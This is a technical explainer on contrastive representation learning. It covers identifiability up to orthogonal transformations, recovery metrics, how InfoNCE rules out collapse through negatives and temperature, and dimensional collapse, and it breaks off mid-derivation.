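# Contrastive learning: how it prevents collapse, and why it recovers latent factors only up to an orthogonal transformation

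## Encoders, latent factors and what "recovered up to" means

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabeled data. The network learns to give similar outputs to pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and different outputs to unrelated inputs. If it were trained only to give related inputs similar outputs, it could return the same output for every input, a failure called complete collapse. Engineers apply contrastive learning to images, video, text and combinations of these, and reuse the outputs for tasks such as classification and search.

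Under certain assumptions about the data, a perfectly trained contrastive network also recovers the variables that generated its inputs, such as the position and colour of an object in an image, without being given them during training. It recovers them only up to an orthogonal transformation, which means the recovered variables may be rotated, reflected or both relative to the true ones.

### The setting

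A simple example is a collection of images that each show one object on a plain background. The images differ only in the object's position along a horizontal line and its colour, which ranges from blue to red. Position and colour are the latent factors, the unobserved variables behind each image. We write them as z = (z₁, z₂), where z₁ is position and z₂ is colour. Both are zero at the middle of their range and have the same spread. The mixing function g turns these factors into an image x = g(z). Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this process to a renderer, which takes "red" and a location as inputs and produces a picture. The mixing function is highly nonlinear. A small move to the right changes the pixels along two edges of the object, while a change of colour alters every pixel inside it.

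The encoder f is the trained network. It maps an image x to a vector called the representation, which in this example also has two coordinates. Applying the renderer g and then the encoder gives the recovery map h = f∘g, which takes the true factors z to the learned coordinates. Nobody can compute h for natural photographs, because g and z are unknown. In synthetic experiments, the researcher chooses z and can compare it directly with the encoder's output. Theorists usually assume that g is injective, meaning that different settings of the factors never produce the same image. This assumption would fail if the object sat in total darkness, because its colour would not affect the pixels and no encoder could recover it.

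A positive pair is two related observations, x = g(z) and x̃ = g(z̃). The second is often an augmentation of the first, such as a shifted or recoloured copy. Neighbouring video frames can also form a pair, since the object moves only slightly between them. So can an image and its caption, although the caption comes from a different mixing function and needs its own encoder. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these sources of pairs as a rule for drawing z̃ given z. The negatives are unrelated images, and the standard loss, InfoNCE, trains the encoder to pick out the positive from among them.

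### From weak guarantees to strong ones

Exact recovery would mean h(z) = z. No theorem about contrastive learning guarantees this, so theorists instead prove that h belongs to a particular class of transformations. Under the definition in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), an encoder identifies the factors "up to" a class if h belongs to that class. To prove an identifiability theorem, theorists show that this holds for every encoder that minimises the loss. A smaller class gives a stronger guarantee.

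| Class that contains h | Example of h(z₁, z₂) | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible nonlinear | the point (z₁, z₂), turned about the origin through an angle of z₁² + z₂² | the information |
| Affine | (2z₁ + z₂ + 1, z₁ + z₂) | straight lines and midpoints |
| Orthogonal | (0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂, 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂) | distances and angles |
| Block-orthogonal | (z₁, −z₂), with each factor in its own block | the separation between groups of factors |
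| Signed permutation | (−z₂, z₁) | the separation between single factors |

Recovering the latent factors only up to an invertible nonlinear map achieves very little, because the raw image is already an invertible nonlinear function of position and colour. Someone with many labelled images could train a second network to undo the distortion, but they could also train a network to recover the factors directly from the pixels.

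An affine guarantee is much more useful. A handful of labelled images is enough to fit a linear regression that predicts position. The point halfway between two representations also corresponds to an object halfway between the two originals in both position and colour. But distances are unreliable. In the table's affine example, a step of (1, 1) in the factors moves the representation by about 3.6, while an equally long step of (1, −1) moves it by 1. A search for the most similar images would therefore return the wrong ones.

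That search works with an orthogonal guarantee, because the nearest representations belong to the objects that are most alike in position and colour together. Linear prediction loses nothing either. If a weight vector w predicts some quantity from the true factors z and A is the orthogonal matrix, then w·z = (Aw)·(Az), so the rotated weights give the same prediction from the rotated representation. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, therefore call the ambiguity inconsequential, since any later task trains at least one linear layer on top of the encoder. But the ambiguity does matter to anyone who wants to interpret a single coordinate. In the table's example, the first coordinate rises as the object moves right and falls as it turns redder, so a change in that coordinate alone does not reveal which of the two happened. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive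 Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, similarly say that affine recovery is often enough for downstream tasks, but that isolating individual factors takes some knowledge of how the data arose.

Block-orthogonal recovery lies in between. Rusak and colleagues proved it for a modified InfoNCE loss with trainable weights, in a setting where some factors vary more than others across a positive pair. Factors that vary equally form a block and can rotate among themselves, but not into other blocks. With two factors, this leaves a full rotation if both vary equally, and otherwise at most a sign flip in each coordinate. Suppose the object can also move up and down, and that its horizontal and vertical positions vary equally across pairs while its colour varies less. Two learned coordinates then hold a rotated mixture of horizontal and vertical position, and a third holds colour alone. A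 user can read or change position as a whole without changing colour.

A signed permutation keeps each factor in its own coordinate, so the user only has to find out which coordinate that is and which way it runs. Hardly any theoretical work aims for more than this. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an example much like this one, in which nothing determines whether position should run from left to right or from right to left. Some theorems, mostly outside contrastive learning, prove a variant in which each coordinate is a curved but invertible function of one factor, for instance (z₁³, −z₂). This is stronger than affine recovery because it keeps the factors separate, but weaker because it distorts their scales.

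### Two scores and what a rotation does to them

Researchers measure recovery mainly with two scores. For the first, R², they fit a linear regression from the representation to the true factors and report the share of each factor's variance that the regression predicts, averaged over factors. Applying an invertible linear map A to the representation, such as a rotation, doesn't change this score. If a matrix B gives the best prediction from the original representation, BA⁻¹ gives the same prediction from the transformed one. An R² of 1 therefore shows that the factors are recovered up to an affine map, but not whether they are recovered up to a more restricted kind of map, such as a rotation.

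The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, compares coordinates one at a time. The experimenter computes the absolute correlation Rᵢⱼ between each true factor i and each learned coordinate j, finds the one-to-one matching π that makes the total correlation largest, and averages over the d matched pairs:

MCC = (1/d) Σᵢ Rᵢ,π(i)

Both scores are still in current use; *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gives this same formula and reports R² beside it.

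If the factors are independent and have equal variance, the rotation in the table gives the first coordinate a correlation of 0.8 with position and 0.6 with colour (ignoring signs), and the second coordinate the reverse. The best matching gives an MCC of 0.8, while R² stays at 1. A 45-degree rotation lowers MCC to about 0.71, the minimum for two factors. MCC can fall further with more factors. With sixteen, a rotation can spread every factor evenly over all coordinates, which lowers MCC to 0.25 without losing any information.

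Zimmermann and colleagues saw this gap in an experiment where ten factors varied uniformly inside a box, the members of a pair differed by Gaussian noise, and the encoder's output was unbounded. R² was 99.6%, but MCC was only 58.3%. They attribute the low MCC to the rotational symmetry of Gaussian noise, which makes rotated copies of the factor space indistinguishable. A low MCC alone could equally mean that the encoder had lost the factors or distorted them nonlinearly, but the high R² suggests that it mixed them linearly.

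Neither MCC nor R² is reliable in all conditions. Joshi and colleagues tested both on artificial representations whose relation to the true factors they had fixed in advance, so flaws in training could not explain the results. MCC rose towards 1 for linearly mixed representations when the true factors were strongly correlated. If red objects nearly always sit on the right, for example, almost any mixture of position and colour will track both. MCC also reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as samples, because the matching step picks out chance correlations. It stayed at 1.0 for a representation that kept one factor and dropped all the others, because it averages only over matched pairs. R² was reliable in the first two tests, and in the third it fell roughly in line with the share of factors that remained, provided the factors were independent.

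### Agreement with the truth and agreement between runs

Most real data comes with no true factors to compare with, so researchers often train the same model twice from different random starting points and compare the two representations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes using MCC for both kinds of comparison, with the true factors when they are available and between runs when they are not.

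Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that all optimal solutions of a training problem agree with each other up to a named class of transformations. Structural identifiability means that they agree, up to such a class, with the variables that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If one run yields A₁z and another yields A₂z, with both matrices orthogonal, then A₂A₁⁻¹ is also orthogonal and maps the first representation to the second. The converse does not hold. Every run might return the same pair of coordinates, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, perhaps because something in the architecture favours those axes. The runs would agree perfectly, but each coordinate would still mix position with colour. High agreement between runs is therefore evidence that training has a stable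 outcome, but not, by itself, that single coordinates match single causes.

### Why images alone are not enough

If position and colour vary independently, an algorithm could try to find them without pairs by looking for two independent quantities that together account for the images. This is the idea behind independent component analysis (ICA), which works when the mixing is linear. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that independent factors mixed by an unknown invertible matrix can be recovered up to order, sign and scale, provided they are not Gaussian. This fails for Gaussian factors because independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a perfectly round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Statisticians have known this for decades in factor analysis as the problem of factor rotation.

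The idea fails if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. One way to build a false solution goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. It starts with any two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that together describe an image, however badly each of them mixes position with colour. It replaces x₁ by its rank among all images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x₂ by its rank, on the same scale, among only those images that share the same x₁. Whatever x₁ is, the second rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of the first. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this works even when the true factors are dependent, so finding independent components does not show that they are the true factors.

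Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave a construction that scrambles the true factors without changing the distribution of the data. It assumes at least two independent factors with a density.

1. Replace each factor by its rank, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian one. The factors now form a round cloud.
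3. Rotate the cloud with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. Its distribution does not change, but every coordinate now depends on every factor.
4. Undo the stretching and then the ranking, one coordinate at a time.

The whole operation, which we call m, produces a new vector z′ = m(z) with exactly the same distribution as z, but each entry of z′ mixes position and colour. Suppose that in a second world z′ holds the true factors and the renderer is g∘m⁻¹. This world produces the same images as the first, with the same frequencies. An encoder that returns position and colour separately is correct in the first world, but in the second each of its outputs mixes the true factors. Even with infinitely many images, we could not tell which world produced them. Non-Gaussian factors solve the problem in the linear case but not in the nonlinear one, because steps 1 and 2 turn any factors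 into Gaussian ones, which brings back the rotation problem.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data and models, so Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that a particular architecture might happen to favour the true solution on a particular dataset. Their experiments give little reason to rely on this. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that random seeds and tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not find a way to identify the good models without using the true factors.

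Recovering the factors therefore needs an extra assumption, mainly about either the mixing function or the data. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) cites a proposal to restrict the mixing function so that small changes in different factors have orthogonal effects in the observation space, which excludes the Darmois solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results that rely on the data being a time series, where position now must be independent of colour a moment ago as well as of colour now. Each time lag adds constraints that a scrambled solution would have to satisfy.

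Positive pairs supply information of this second kind. Suppose position and colour are Gaussian, and take the nonlinear example from the table, which turns each point through an angle equal to its squared distance from the origin. This moves points around circles and leaves the round cloud unchanged, so ruling it out takes pairs rather than single images. Suppose the second member of each pair lies a short step from the first, with every direction equally likely. For a point at distance 2 from the origin, the transformation keeps a step of 0.1 along the circle at 0.1 but stretches a step of 0.1 outwards to about 0.8. The transformed pairs no longer spread evenly in all directions, so an encoder that produced them would fit the pairs worse than one that left the factors unscrambled.

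This depends on an assumption about how the members of a pair differ, which is hard to check for real augmentations. The pairs must also vary every factor. Zaliaduonis and colleagues' analysis implies that if colour never changed within a pair, the encoder would lack the information to recover the geometry of the factors from pairs alone. Even with ideal pairs, rotating the factors doesn't change the loss, because it preserves the length of every step and leaves every direction equally likely. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem for contrastive learning therefore guarantees recovery only up to an orthogonal transformation.

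## How the contrastive loss rules out a constant representation

Suppose we train an encoder only to minimise the average squared distance between f(x) and f(x̃) over positive pairs. The lowest possible loss is zero, and an encoder that maps every image to the same vector achieves it. If the pairs vary every factor, only a constant encoder like this can. In the coloured-object example, a chain of pairs, each a small step apart, connects any two images, so an encoder that maps both members of every pair to the same point must map all images to that point.

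*Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006) pointed out this problem and prevented it by adding a second term to the loss for dissimilar pairs of inputs. It built on *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, 2005), which trained a network so that distances between its outputs approximated differences in meaning between its inputs. In the 2006 version, a similar pair whose outputs are a distance D apart contributes ½D² to the loss. A dissimilar pair contributes ½(m − D)² if D is smaller than a chosen margin m, and nothing otherwise. The paper compares the first term to a spring that pulls similar points together, and the second to a spring that pushes dissimilar points apart until the distance between them is m. A constant encoder makes D = 0 for every pair, so each dissimilar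 pair adds ½m² to the loss.

### InfoNCE, term by term

InfoNCE compares one positive with many negatives at once, whereas the margin loss scores each pair separately. It derives from noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training it to tell real data from noise. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, adapted the technique to representations and named the loss. They trained a network on speech to recognise which later moment of a recording belonged to a given context, with random other moments as negatives. A linear classifier on the resulting representation then identified the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on the speaker labels.

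*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduces SimCLR, a method for images. Its positive pair is two copies of one photograph, augmented with random crops, colour distortions and blur. SimCLR applies the loss to the output of the projection head, a small network on top of the encoder. A constant encoder would make the head's output constant, so ruling out a constant output also rules out a constant encoder.

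For an anchor x, a positive x̃ and M negatives x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

averaged over anchors, positives and negatives. Most implementations rescale every output to length 1, so the outputs lie on a circle or, with more dimensions, on a sphere. The dot product of two outputs is then their cosine similarity: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The temperature τ is a positive number, chosen in advance, that sets how much a given difference in similarity matters. The fraction is the positive's softmax share, which we can read as the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct answer when it has to find the positive among M + 1 candidates. The loss is therefore the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier.

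A constant encoder maps every input to the same unit vector, so every dot product is 1 and every exponential is e^(1/τ). The positive pair's share of the sum of exponentials is 1/(M + 1), so the loss is exactly log(M + 1), the same as from assigning equal probability to all M + 1 candidates. This value doesn't depend on the temperature or on which vector the encoder outputs.

Dividing the fraction through by the positive's exponential makes it clear how an encoder can do better. If s₊ is the anchor's similarity to the positive and sᵢ its similarity to negative i, then

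L = log( 1 + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − s₊)/τ) ).

If every negative is less similar to the anchor than the positive is, every exponential is below 1 and the loss is below log(M + 1). The average loss can fall below log(M + 1) only if the members of a pair are related. If x̃ were a random image unrelated to x, a constant encoder would be optimal, because no encoder could do better than guessing at random. The loss therefore rules out complete collapse as a minimum when pairs share information and the encoder is flexible enough to use it.

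### Four points on a circle

Suppose four inputs have representations on a circle, with τ = 0.5. Each input's positive is an identical copy, so s₊ = 1, and its negatives are the other three inputs. A negative with similarity s to the anchor adds exp(2(s − 1)) to the sum. This is 1 if the negative coincides with the anchor, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 if it is at right angles to the anchor, and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 if it is on the opposite side of the circle. In each of the following arrangements, all four inputs have the same loss by symmetry.

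| Arrangement | Similarity to the three negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 90 degrees apart | 0, 0, −1 | log(1 + 2e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = log 1.289 ≈ 0.25 |
| Two opposite clusters of two | 1, −1, −1 | log(1 + 1 + 2e⁻⁴) = log 2.037 ≈ 0.71 |
| Complete collapse | 1, 1, 1 | log(1 + 3) = log 4 ≈ 1.39 |

A loss that used only positive pairs would be zero for all three arrangements, since each positive coincides with its anchor. The differences between their contrastive losses therefore come entirely from the negatives. In the second arrangement, almost all of the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from assigning equal probability to two inputs at the same point.

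The even arrangement scores 0.25 whichever inputs are neighbours, so two red objects could sit next to each other or on opposite sides of the circle. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, use a similar four-point picture to argue that the task of telling individual images apart carries no information about which different images are alike. They attribute the sensible arrangements seen in practice to heavy augmentation and the convolutional network. Identical copies are an extreme case, and when the members of a pair differ slightly in position and colour, the pairs themselves show which images are close.

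### Attraction, repulsion and temperature

The gradient shows how training separates the points. Write u for the anchor's output, v for the positive's and wᵢ for those of the negatives, and let p₊ and pᵢ be their softmax shares, which add up to 1. The loss is

L = −u·v/τ + log( exp(u·v/τ) + Σᵢ exp(u·wᵢ/τ) ).

The derivative of the first term with respect to u is −v/τ. The derivative of the logarithm is the average of all the candidates, weighted by their shares, divided by τ. Gradient descent therefore moves the anchor in the direction

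−∂L/∂u = (1/τ) [ (1 − p₊)v − Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ ].

The first term pulls the anchor toward its positive, and the second pushes it away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share. Because the shares add up to 1, the pull has the same weight as all the pushes combined, as Wang and Liu note. Both weights approach 0 as the positive's share approaches 1.

In the evenly spread arrangement, the positive has a share of 0.78, the two neighbours have 0.105 each and the opposite point has 0.014. Each neighbour pushes about seven times as hard as the opposite point, but the two push from opposite sides, so their effects cancel. The remaining force points straight out from the centre of the circle. It changes nothing because the output's length is fixed at 1, so the arrangement is at rest.

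Complete collapse is also a stationary point of the loss. If v and every wᵢ equal the same vector c, the bracket becomes (1 − p₊ − Σᵢ pᵢ)c, which is zero. The gradients on the outputs of the positive and the negatives are parallel to c, so they cannot move those outputs around the sphere either. A network that starts in exact collapse will therefore stay there under gradient descent.

But this point is not a minimum. In the four-point example it is the worst possible arrangement, because no similarity can exceed 1 and so no negative can add more than 1 to the sum. When positives are not identical to their anchors, we can check what happens close to collapse, where all the similarities are nearly equal. To first order, the loss there is

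L ≈ log(M + 1) + Σᵢ (sᵢ − s₊) / ((M + 1)τ).

Any slight variation in the outputs that makes positives more similar than negatives on average lowers the loss. Whether a network can produce that variation depends on its architecture and data. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) analysed the loss near the point where a linear encoder returns zero for every input, and found that small nonlinear networks had a very similar landscape. The guarantee against collapse therefore applies to the minima of the loss, not to every point where training could stop.

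The temperature τ determines how the repulsion is divided among the negatives. If two negatives have similarities sᵢ and sⱼ to the anchor, the ratio of their weights is exp((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ). For similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the nearer negative has about 1.5 times the weight of the other at τ = 1 and about 300 times at τ = 0.07. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative matters, and as τ grows, the weights approach equality.

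Wang and Liu tested both limits on four image datasets. A model trained with the zero-temperature limit learned nothing useful. A linear classifier on representations trained with equal pushes reached 39.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 56.4% for InfoNCE at τ = 0.3. When they kept the pushes equal but applied them only to the nearest 4,095 negatives, accuracy rose to 55.7%. Most of the benefit of the softmax weights seems to come from concentrating the repulsion on negatives that the encoder might confuse with the anchor.

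### Alignment and uniformity

With very many negatives, the loss separates into two parts. We take a factor of M out of the sum in the denominator, which adds log M to the loss and turns the sum over negatives into an average. As M grows, this average approaches its expected value and the positive's own contribution to the denominator disappears. What is left is

L − log M → −(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(x̃) ] + Eₓ log E_x⁻ exp( f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ ).

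*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) proved this limit and named the two parts alignment and uniformity. The alignment term is smallest when both members of every positive pair have the same representation. The uniformity term is smallest when the representations are spread evenly over the sphere, provided some encoder can achieve this.

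On the circle with τ = 0.5, a constant encoder scores −2 on the first part of the loss (alignment) and +2 on the second (uniformity), for a total of 0. An encoder that maps positives to the same point but spreads its outputs evenly around the circle also scores −2 on alignment. The average of exp(2 cos θ) around the circle is about 2.28, so this encoder scores log 2.28 ≈ 0.82 on uniformity, and its total loss is lower, at about −1.18.

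The two parts of the loss conflict when the members of a pair differ in their latent factors. By the chain argument above, perfect alignment would then mean collapse, so the best encoder has to leave some distance between the members. That distance depends on how far apart their factors tend to be, which is how the loss constrains the geometry of the latent space.

Wang and Isola also measured alignment by the average distance between the members of positive pairs, and uniformity by the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs of inputs, for a fixed t. They trained several hundred encoders on images and text with different losses and settings, and those that did well on both measures tended to do best on later tasks. Training directly on the two measures worked about as well as the contrastive loss or better on images, but worse on BookCorpus, a collection of books.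 When they gave alignment too much weight, the encoder collapsed to a single point. This collapse is the most direct evidence that uniformity prevents collapse, since the other results are largely correlations across encoders that differed in several ways.

Greater uniformity does not always improve accuracy. When Wang and Liu lowered the temperature from 0.3 to 0.07 on CIFAR-100, the representations became more uniform but accuracy fell from 56.4% to 51.8%. Contrastive encoders that avoid a constant output can also still suffer dimensional collapse, in which the outputs fill only a lower-dimensional subspace of the available dimensions, as Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) note in *To Compress or Not to Compress*.

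In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) interpret uniformity as an estimate of the entropy of the representations, which measures how widely they are spread. SimCLR estimates this entropy from how crowded the neighbourhood of each output is. On this view, methods that prevent collapse without negatives, such as those that penalise the covariance of the outputs, correspond to other ways of estimating entropy.

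### What the negatives cost

The simplest source of negatives is the rest of the training batch. SimCLR makes two views of each of B images and, as *BatchSampler* (2023) describes, contrasts each positive pair with the other 2(B − 1) views. A batch of 256 images gives each pair 510 negatives, so a constant encoder has a loss of log 511 ≈ 6.24. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun list the need for large batches as one of the main drawbacks of contrastive methods, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) proposes a replacement for InfoNCE because InfoNCE fails in small batches.

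Using few negatives can be a problem partly because the gradient can become too small. Suppose τ = 0.07, the positive has similarity 0.9 and every negative has similarity 0.3. With three negatives, their combined share of the softmax is about 0.0006, so the anchor barely moves. With 4,095 negatives, the combined share is about 0.44, and training continues to separate the anchor from them. A memory bank, which stores averages of earlier outputs, can supply this many negatives without large batches. Wang and Liu took their negatives from one while training with batches of 128 images.

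It is less clear whether additional negatives always help. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a theory based on hidden classes that predicts too many negatives reduce performance. Most experiments contradicted this prediction, but later researchers found some support for it and attributed the harm to how negatives are usually sampled.

Random sampling also produces false negatives, which *Explaining, Analyzing, and Probing Representations of Self-Supervised Learning Models* (2023) defines as inputs that the loss treats as a negative pair even though they belong to the same class in a later task. With ten equally common classes, about 410 of 4,095 random negatives share the anchor's class. They tend to resemble the anchor, so they have some of the largest weights in the gradient, and lowering the temperature increases those weights. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) therefore describes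 a dilemma between spreading representations out and tolerating false negatives, and adapts the temperature during training to ease it.

Wang and Liu measured this tolerance as the average similarity between images of the same class. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.10 at τ = 0.07 to 0.27 at τ = 0.3 and 0.34 at τ = 1. Classification accuracy was highest at τ = 0.3 and fell to 48.3% at τ = 1, where the representations were least uniform.

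The theory of recovering latent factors assumes that negatives come from the whole data distribution, which includes images whose position and colour nearly match the anchor's. These false negatives are therefore not errors in the same sense, and removing them would change what the optimal encoder represents.

### The mutual-information reading

Van den Oord and colleagues worked out what an optimal encoder would represent. Given one positive and M negatives in random order, Bayes' rule makes the probability that a candidate x̃ is the positive proportional to

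p(x̃ | x) / p(x̃).

This density ratio is how many times more likely x̃ is as a partner of x than as a random draw. The loss is smallest when exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) is proportional to the ratio for every x, provided the encoder can represent that ratio.

The average logarithm of the ratio over positive pairs is the mutual information I(x; x̃), which measures how much one member of a pair reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that

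I(x; x̃) ≥ log(M + 1) − L.

A constant encoder makes the right-hand side zero, and a lower loss shows that the members of a pair share more information. This encouraged the idea that contrastive learning works because it maximises the mutual information between the representations of two views.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that maximising mutual information can explain only a small part of contrastive learning's success. Mutual information does not change under smooth invertible transformations, so the earlier nonlinear example, which turns points about the origin by different angles, preserves all the mutual information between the members of a pair. Maximising mutual information therefore gives no reason to prefer the true factors to this distorted version.

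Their experiments used images of handwritten digits, with the top and bottom halves of an image as the positive pair. They first used encoders that are invertible by construction, so the mutual information was already as high as possible and could not change. Training with InfoNCE nevertheless improved the accuracy of a linear classifier on the representation. They then trained an encoder with the same invertible architecture to make linear classification difficult, and accuracy fell below the roughly 85% that a linear classifier reaches on raw pixels. Both encoders had the maximum mutual information, so mutual information cannot have caused the difference in accuracy.

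Another experiment varied the critic, the function that scores how well two representations match. A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound on mutual information, and a small neural network did so for a related estimator, but the encoder trained with it barely beat raw pixels. Simpler critics based on dot products gave looser bounds but clearly better representations. This makes sense if the geometry of the representation is what matters, because a flexible critic can recover the relation between x and x̃ from a distorted representation, while a dot product can only use similarities the encoder has already put there.

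The bound also requires independent negatives. Tschannen and colleagues showed that the InfoNCE estimate can exceed the true mutual information when the negatives are dependent, yet practitioners often choose dependent negatives because they work well. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a linear classifier recognised speech sounds with 65.5% accuracy when the negatives came from the anchor's own speaker and 64.6% when they came from mixed speakers. The difference is small, but it favours same-speaker negatives, whereas the mutual-information view implies that negatives should be independent.

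Even with independent negatives, the bound can never exceed log(M + 1). *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that the true mutual information for natural images is probably higher. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, found that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even below this ceiling, because it tightly bounds a different quantity, a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the divergence that is averaged to give mutual information is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. They corrected the problem by adding a case in which no candidate is the positive. This made their estimates of mutual information more accurate, but the representations did not get better at later tasks.

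Mikulasch and Zenke compared objectives with and without an added term that maximises mutual information, and found no systematic difference in performance on natural images. They explain that spreading the representations out already encourages an invertible encoder, which preserves all the mutual information.

Tschannen and colleagues propose metric learning as a better explanation. With a dot-product critic and a shared encoder, InfoNCE matches an earlier metric-learning loss, which trains a network to place each anchor closer to its positive than to any of several negatives. On this view, the choice of similarity measure and negatives is central to what the encoder learns. The density ratio remains useful under either interpretation because it specifies the similarity an optimal encoder must assign to each pair of inputs.

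## Collapse onto fewer dimensions

Negatives rule out a constant encoder, but they don't make the encoder use every available dimension. Suppose the outputs have three coordinates, so they lie on an ordinary sphere, and at some point in training they are all on its equator. The gradient moves each output along a weighted sum of other outputs, and any such sum lies in the plane of the equator. The negatives can therefore spread the outputs around the equator but cannot push them towards the poles. The four evenly spread points of the earlier example would stay on the equator with a loss of 0.25, although moving them to the corners of a regular tetrahedron would lower the loss to 0.19.

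In the most extreme case of dimensional collapse, all outputs lie on one line. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proves that this case is a stationary point of InfoNCE. The paper also links collapse to large learning rates, which make the push from the negatives overshoot and shift the average output. In its experiment, a learning rate of 1 drove the outputs onto a line.

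### Detecting collapse from the singular values

Collapse may not be visible in any single coordinate. If an encoder returns (t, t), where t has variance 1 across images, both coordinates vary but every output lies on a diagonal line. The covariance matrix reveals this. For N representations rᵢ with mean r̄, it is

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)(rᵢ − r̄)ᵀ.

The singular values of the representation's covariance matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variance. In the example they are 2 and 0, so the representation has collapsed along the second direction. Rotating the representation does not change these values.

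In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Jing, Vincent and colleagues applied this test to a SimCLR model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The projection head's output had 128 dimensions, and some of the singular values dropped to zero. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports the same problem on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a probabilistic variant of SimCLR nearly doubled the number of dominant directions.

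A singular value can be zero even when no information is missing. If the inputs vary only in position and colour, an encoder that represents both linearly in 128 coordinates has 126 singular values of zero but preserves both factors.

### Two causes in linear networks

Jing and colleagues identified two mechanisms that cause collapse. The first needs only a single linear layer, f(x) = Wx. Augmentation adds random noise to x, and the loss is InfoNCE with squared distances in place of dot products. With very small learning steps, the weights change at the rate

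dW/dt = WX, where X = C_data − C_aug,

C_data = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ,

C_aug = Σᵢ (1 − αᵢᵢ)(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀ.

αᵢⱼ is the softmax share of negative j for anchor i, and αᵢᵢ is the share of the positive. C_data measures how much different inputs vary in each direction, and C_aug measures how much augmentation changes a single input. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)exp(Xt). Training then multiplies the encoder's sensitivity along each eigenvector of X by exp(λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

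Suppose the encoder receives position and colour directly, and augmentation changes an object's colour more than colour varies between images. If λ is 0.5 for position and −0.5 for colour, then by t = 10 sensitivity to position has grown by a factor of about 148 and sensitivity to colour has shrunk by the same factor. The encoder drops colour because colour no longer helps identify the positive. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 16-dimensional Gaussian data, where strong noise in eight of the dimensions made singular values of W vanish.

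The proof is an idealisation because it treats X as fixed, although the softmax shares in X change as W changes. The authors expect the threshold for "strong" augmentation in a nonlinear network to depend on more complicated properties of the augmentation and on the network's capacity.

The second mechanism operates even when augmentation is weak in every direction, so that all eigenvalues of X are positive. It needs at least two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, whose weights change at the rates

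dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀW₂W₁X and dW₂/dt = W₂W₁XW₁ᵀ.

The difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant while the weights themselves grow without limit. Provided the singular values are distinct, the two layers therefore align: the directions in which the first layer's output is strongest become those to which the second layer responds most. Each direction then has one singular value in each layer, and these change at the rates

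dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²c and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²c,

where c = vᵀXv is a positive number that measures how strongly the data favour that direction v.

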